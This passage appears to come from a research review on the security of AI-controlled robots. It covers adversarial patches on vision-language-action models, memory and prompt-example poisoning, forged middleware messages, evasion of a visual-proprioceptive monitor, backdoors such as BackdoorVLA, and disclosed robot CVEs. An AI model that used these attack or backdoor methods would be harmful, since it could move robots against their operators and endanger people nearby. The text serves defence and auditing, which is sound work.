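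The neurons also differed between the two attacks. In FastWAM-Joint and Faster-WAM, restoring the neurons chosen for one attack removed only 16 to 35% of the other attack's effect. Both attacks reached FastWAM-Joint's action expert mainly through its last few layers, so an auditor who recorded only the layer numbers would have missed the change of route.

Which part is weakest therefore depends on both the model and the attack. The last two models in the table are only weak evidence against this, because the constraint worked less well on them. Their predicted videos were still further from normal than they would have been under random noise, so the constraint did less to force the attack onto a different route.

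A normal-looking predicted video doesn't prove that the action is normal. *BadWAM* (2026) points out that a monitor that checks only the video can miss an action that doesn't match it. The reverse mismatch occurred in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026), where an attack corrupted the predicted future while the robot could still do its tasks.

### What a comparison of attacks can show

In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) locate the weak part of vision-language-action models (VLAs) by comparing patches with different objectives on OpenVLA. One patch's objective was only to draw the model's attention to itself as the model chose an action. Another's was to disturb the image features and their match with the instruction. The attention patch caused far more failures, and they conclude that hijacked attention is the main reason the robot fails.

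This is weaker evidence than restoration because it compares attacks, and an attack's objective doesn't limit what the attack changes. A patch optimised to attract attention also alters the image features. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, a patch optimised only to cause wrong actions made the encoder respond as if there were a second robot arm in the scene. The attention patch may also have done better just because its objective was easier to optimise.

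*VLAGuard* also includes pictures of attention settling on the patch and staying there. The pictures show that attention changed during the failure, but not that the change caused the failure. Yin and Zhang don't report a restoration test, in which they would keep the attacked image, copy in only the attention weights from a clean run, and measure how far the movement returned to normal.

### Tracing a judgement about safety

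A planner that judges whether a request is dangerous makes a different kind of decision, and may have to combine evidence from the image and the words. Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, traced such judgements in three vision-language models (VLMs), without a robot or an attacker. In one test, the picture showed a railing at the edge of a drop, and the user asked about standing "behind" the railing or, in the unsafe version, "beyond" it. The model had to answer whether the picture and question were safe together, and the researchers copied activations between the two versions.

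In the early layers, copying the activations for the changed word switched the verdict, while copying those for the last token of the input had almost no effect. In the late layers, the reverse was true. Copying the last token's activations became effective at layer 45 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 19 of 28 in InternVL3-8B and 26 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. These layers were almost the same when the picture changed instead of the word. Testing the wrong token or depth could therefore make a decisive word or object appear to have no influence.

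By that stage, a simple probe on the last token could predict the model's answer on the picture pairs with 88 to 97% accuracy. It was worse at predicting the correct answer, because the models were often wrong. They were right about both versions in only 15 to 25 of the 60 pairs. A monitor that read the answer from inside a robot's planner would repeat the planner's mistakes, including any that an attacker had caused.

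Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues point out that their patching shows which activations can change a verdict, but not which are necessary. They also patched only pairs that the model had judged correctly. A successful attack makes the model judge wrongly, and it may work through different activations.

### Does repairing the located part protect the robot?

Restoration can only serve as a diagnosis, because a working robot has no clean run to copy from. A builder might instead cut the route that carries most of the damage. Dai and colleagues came close to testing this when they attacked four OpenWAM models that differ only in which parts of the model can draw on which others. Two of the models lack this route, so their action expert receives nothing from the predicted video. Under attack, these two still completed at most 0.5% of their tasks, and their arms moved further towards the attacker's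 target than those of the other two.

Retraining has worked better. Yin and Zhang retrained OpenVLA's vision encoder so that a patch would no longer change what the model attends to. They then optimised a new attention patch against the retrained model, which failed 25.9% of the time, compared with 100% before retraining and 23.2% without any patch. On a real arm, retraining raised success under attack from 23.0% to 67.4%, close to the 71.6% without a patch. When they left the attention term out of the training, the failure rate was 87.5%. This is better evidence that attention matters than their comparison of patches, although retraining could have changed other things too.

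In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) report similar results for a simpler version of the repair. Both papers come from the same group, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Yin and Zhang also tested the encoder repair by Xu and colleagues, which had undone just under half the damage from the patch it was designed for. It gave almost no protection against the attention patch, and the repaired model still failed 96.6% of the time. Yin and Zhang's own repair held up against every patch they tried, but they describe re-optimising only the attention patch. They warn that future patches might imitate objects named in the instruction.

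Other defences do not change the model's weights. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* describes one that hides suspicious parts of the camera image from the encoder when the images disagree with the arm's joint sensors. Under eight attacks, the defence raised OpenVLA's success rates from 0–10% to 40–75%. A real arm under attack succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts with the defence and 5 of 20 without it.

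The team then optimised new patches to evade this check. The better a patch evaded detection, the less damage it did, until it was about as harmless as a random pattern. For this type of attack, the check did not just move the weakness elsewhere. But it can't detect an attack that makes the robot misidentify an object without altering the image of the arm.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edits suspicious parts of the image and uses the model's attention to choose between the edits. With these edits, OpenVLA completed 38 to 55% of its attempts under four types of patch, but each control step took about half a second on average.

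Repairing the layers that a trace identifies has been tested most directly in VLMs that answer questions, without a robot. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) blocked layers to see which affected jailbreaks most, and found that the middle layers did. Blocking these layers made jailbreaks succeed *more* often, so the layers probably help the model recognise harm. Fu and colleagues then removed directions typical of harmful inputs from the activations there. On two benchmarks, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 20–46% to below 10%, with a small loss of general ability.

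The choice of directions mattered more than the choice of layer. Removing random directions had almost no effect. In Qwen2.5-VL, the average attack success rate was 11.5% after a repair in the middle layers, 12.1% after one in the early layers and 13.8% after one in the late layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, the rates were 21.7%, 26.8% and 23.8%, in the same order. The repair worked best in the located layers, the middle ones, in both models, but by only 0.6 points in Qwen2.5-VL.

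After a repair, a builder can search for new attacks on the model to check whether the weakness has only moved. The original attack may fail only because the repair blocked its route, so the search should include attacks with different constraints. If a new attack succeeds, the builder should trace it from the beginning.

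## Weak points outside the model: memory, software links and the supply chain

A builder who has repaired a model and found no new attack on it has protected only the model. The model relies on stored notes, position readings and messages from other programs, and separate programs carry out its decisions. An attacker who corrupts any of these can send the arm to the wrong place even if the model works perfectly.

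### Where researchers have looked

Liu and colleagues surveyed 58 attack records and 61 defence records, collected up to 15 August 2026, and sorted them by twelve "attack surfaces", or possible entry points.

| Surface | Attack records (of 58) | Defence records (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Model, training data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Context, memory and retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |
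| Text and signs in the surroundings | 10 | 5 |
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| World state, location and joint readings | 4 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Actions, code, tools and skills | 29 | 46 |
| Middleware, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Other robots | 4 | 4 |
| Execution control and availability | 5 | 18 |

Half the attacks involve sensors and half involve the action interface, where the model's output becomes a command. Three quarters of the defences cover the action interface, and about a third of those also cover execution control. Few of the recorded attacks or defences involve memory, middleware or trust between robots.

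The counts don't show where attacks enter, because one record can count at several surfaces, including those the attack only passes through. All 29 attacks on the action interface also count at another surface. One of them is RoboPAIR, which enters through the user's words. The defence counts can also mislead, because RoboGuard counts as protecting the world state even though it relies on the robot's map being accurate.

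Liu and colleagues warn that the paper counts measure researchers' attention rather than risk. Sensors and actions attract many papers partly because VLAs are popular and attacks on them are easy to measure. Memory, cloud services and robot fleets may matter a great deal in working products, even though few papers study them.

### Stored memory and retrieved documents

Some robots save notes about past tasks and retrieve them later. Suppose the card that names the green bowl lies on the table for one afternoon, and the robot saves a note that red blocks belong in the green bowl. A week later the card is gone and the user asks for the purple bowl. The software retrieves the note and adds it to the planner's prompt, and the planner chooses the green bowl.

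Nothing in that day's images or instructions explains the mistake. Liu and colleagues compare such a note to a lasting break-in, because brief access to the robot can affect many later tasks. Automatic summaries can make the problem worse, since software that condenses ten notes into one may keep the false claim and drop any mention of the card.

A log of the full prompt would reveal the note. To trace it to the card, the investigator also needs to know when the robot wrote the note and which image, person or document it came from. Deleting the note and rerunning the task would show whether it caused the mistake. An auditor who starts every trial with an empty memory would miss this weakness.

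Attackers can also target the worked examples in a planner's prompt. Liu and colleagues describe an attack that altered a few of these examples so that the model wrote faulty programs under certain conditions. The attack did not change the model's weights, so testing the model without those examples would not have revealed the problem.

Suggested protections for memory include checking the source of each note before saving it, quarantining doubtful notes and letting old ones expire. Li and colleagues point out in *Safety in Embodied AI* that memory can also expose private information. A builder who keeps more records for investigators therefore has more information to protect.

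### The robot's record of itself and its surroundings

If an attacker swaps the positions of two bowls in the object list, the planner still writes "put the red block in the purple bowl", as the user asked, but the skill library sends the arm to the green one. If false feedback indicates that the gripper is holding the block, the robot may move on to the next step with an empty gripper. A false location can shift every movement of a wheeled robot.

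Filters that look for malicious instructions are unlikely to catch this, because a false position contains no suspicious words. It is useful to log the raw sensor data and the name of the program that last changed each item in the record. An investigator can then rerun the detector on the saved image. If it puts the bowls in the right places, something probably altered the record after detection. If it repeats the mistake, the fault probably lies in the image or the detector.

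Joint readings don't come from an image, but the investigator can still compare them with the arm's position in the camera's view. A mismatch shows that one of the two is wrong, though not which one.

### Messages between the robot's programs

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS) or its successor, ROS 2, as middleware, which is software that passes messages between other programs. One program publishes messages, such as object positions or joint commands, on a named topic, and every program subscribed to that topic receives them. ROS 2 usually sends these messages through a messaging standard called DDS. If the programs don't check who sent a message, an attacker on the same network may be able to publish messages too.

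How a forged message leads to movement depends on its topic. A forged object position passes through the planner and the skill library, but a forged joint command goes straight to the controller, so the logged plan looks correct while the arm does something else. Liu and colleagues argue that language models make some forged messages more powerful. A corrupted topic in an older robot might affect only one control program, but in a newer robot, software may turn the message into text, which the model may then use as evidence in all its reasoning.

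A forged message may look legitimate in a log kept only by the receiving program. If the sending programs also log their messages, an investigator can look for a received message that no legitimate program sent.

Cryptographic signatures let the receiver reject such messages immediately, as long as the keys stay secret. Liu and colleagues cite a demonstration in which researchers compromised an autonomous platform by stealing the keys from a secured ROS 2 system.

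### The connection to a remote model

When the planner runs on a provider's servers, someone who controls the connection could change the request or the reply. For example, the planner might output "purple" but the robot receive "green". This would look like a planner error in the robot's log.

Resending the saved request helps a little. If the planner now answers correctly every time, the investigator has reason to suspect the connection, but the provider may have updated the model without notice. The provider's record of the original reply, or a signature on that reply, would be much better evidence.

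Encryption and proper identity checks prevent most tampering of this kind, but developers sometimes leave them out. LeRobot, the open-source robot software from Hugging Face, can run a robot's policy on a separate server that receives observations and returns actions. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), versions up to 0.5.1 neither encrypted this link nor checked who was using it. An attacker who could reach the link over the network could run their own code on the server or the robot's computer.

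The Hacker News (2026) reported the flaw as critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The server sends commands to the robot's joints (Tech Times, *ICRA 2026 Day 2*, 2026), so anyone who controls the server can move the robot without fooling the model. As of June 2026, the developers had written a fix but had not yet included it in a stable release.

### Other robots

Robots that work together also have to determine which of each other's messages to accept. For example, one robot might report that it has moved the purple bowl to the left of the table, and a second might record this and move its arm there. Liu and colleagues describe InfectBot, a simulated attack in which one compromised robot led others into unsafe actions.

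Before acting, the second robot can check the claim against its own camera, and check who made it and whether that robot has the authority to make it. Agreement among several robots helps only if each has made its own observation. If three robots repeat a message from a fourth, they provide no more evidence than the fourth did. The log therefore has to include the original source of each claim as well as the robot that passed it on.

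### Backdoors and the origin of a failure

An attacker can also corrupt the model before the builder receives it. Someone who can alter the training data or the weights can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. The trigger can be a word, an object or a particular situation.

In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues planted backdoors in three VLAs and tested them in simulation. One kind was meant only to make the robot fail when it saw a certain object. The other, BackdoorVLA, was meant to make the robot carry out a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker when an object and a phrase appeared together. To plant BackdoorVLA, they altered 4% of the training demonstrations.

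| Model | Robot failed its task (%) | Robot carried out the attacker's sequence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 98.1 | 75.4 |
| SpatialVLA | 98.3 | 51.6 |
| π0-fast | 98.7 | 48.2 |

The first column includes tasks the robot would have failed anyway. Directing the robot was harder than stopping it, and the results varied widely between task sets. For OpenVLA, the attacker's sequence succeeded in every trial on one set but in only 19.2% of trials on the long tasks. On a real arm controlled by π0-fast, the sequence succeeded half the time.

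Backdoors are hard to find by ordinary testing because attackers design them to leave normal performance intact. Testing that changes one input at a time could also miss a backdoor like BackdoorVLA if its trigger object and trigger phrase have no effect separately.

Even when an auditor sees the failure, the usual tests may lead to the wrong repair. Suppose a supplier's object detector has a backdoor that makes it label the green bowl "purple" whenever a certain toy is on the table. Correcting the detector's output makes the run succeed, so the failure looks like a perception error. Removing the toy also works, so the toy looks like an ordinary visual distraction. Both results are accurate, but neither shows that the backdoor came in through the supply chain. A builder who trains the detector on more pictures of the toy may remove that trigger but leave others from the same supplier in place.

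The investigator can run a detector from a different source on the saved images. If only the supplier's detector makes the mistake, its weights are the likely problem, though an accidental gap in the training data could have the same effect. The best evidence of a planted backdoor would be training examples that pair the toy with the wrong label. Finding them requires a record of the data used to train the model and who supplied it.

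A fingerprint of the weights changes if anyone alters them, so it can show that the robot is running the file the supplier delivered, but not that the file was free of backdoors. Further training by the builder may not remove a backdoor. Liu and colleagues list an attack called INFUSE that is designed to survive such training.

Much robot training data now comes from people the robot's builder doesn't know. By June 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 58,000 robot datasets from its users, according to Tech Times. UA.News' *Robotics data became the second most popular data type on Hugging Face* adds that thousands of people publish recordings from their own robots. A builder who combines many such datasets may find it hard to trace a bad example, though this isn't evidence that any of the data is poisoned.

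Language-model planners can have backdoors too. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) describes PROTEA, which uses a separate language model as a judge and is designed to detect unsafe plans before the robot carries them out. Liu and colleagues caution that such a judge can share the planner's weaknesses if both use the same model or the same false information about the scene.

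### Security flaws in commercial robots

The flaws described below, which researchers disclosed in commercial robots in 2025 and 2026, gave attackers a way in through ordinary software rather than the model.

**Wireless set-up.** In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in how four robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including humanoids and four-legged models, receive their Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. An attacker nearby could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others within range, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The robots had the same flaw because they share firmware, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports that the security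 company Alias Robotics also found that all G1 humanoids used the same built-in encryption key.

In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published another way to take over the G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the attack combined weaknesses in the robot's Bluetooth connection, firmware and mobile app with others in Unitree's cloud service. One of the flaws involved a function for uploading files to the robot's chatbot, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026). Of all these cases, this one comes closest to involving a language model, but the fault was in how the software stored the file, not in how the model used its contents. Unitree corrected its cloud service in July and on 1 September released firmware that reportedly blocks the attack, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Laflamme had not checked the new firmware.

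**Internal messages and controls.** Unitree's four-legged Go2 did not check who sent messages on one of its DDS topics. An attacker on the same network could use this to store code that stayed on the robot after a restart, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026).

The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, had a control page with no login. Modern Robotics reports that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it, and that a separate flaw let an attacker shut out the real operator. As of 4 December 2026, INCIBE listed no fix.

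**Cloud accounts.** In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal was building a remote control app for a DJI Romo robot vacuum when he gained access to about 6,700 of the vacuums around the world. DJI's servers had poor access control, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. Shark's vacuums had a similar problem, which Shark fixed on its servers in July. A robot with a remote planner also depends on a cloud service to keep strangers out, although neither of these cases involved fooling a language model.

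This kind of weakness existed before language-model robots. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) attributes the remote hacking of a Jeep in 2015 to a failure to check that new code was genuine. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, released a larger collection of flaws in a free public database. Modern Robotics reports that 167 of the database's 255 robot-specific records describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for only half the robot records, compared with 90% of the AI software records.

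These records don't show that models are safer than the software around them. Security databases mostly list faults in particular products or versions, which a company can patch. If a planner follows instructions written on a card on the table, that might not be recorded as a security flaw.

Someone who has taken over the robot's computer can move the arm without misleading the model, and can also delete or rewrite the logs. The builder should therefore send copies of the logs, including records of logins, software changes and newly paired devices, to a separate machine as the robot works. If the arm moves without a matching command from the planner or policy, the builder may be able to tell from those copies who or what moved it.
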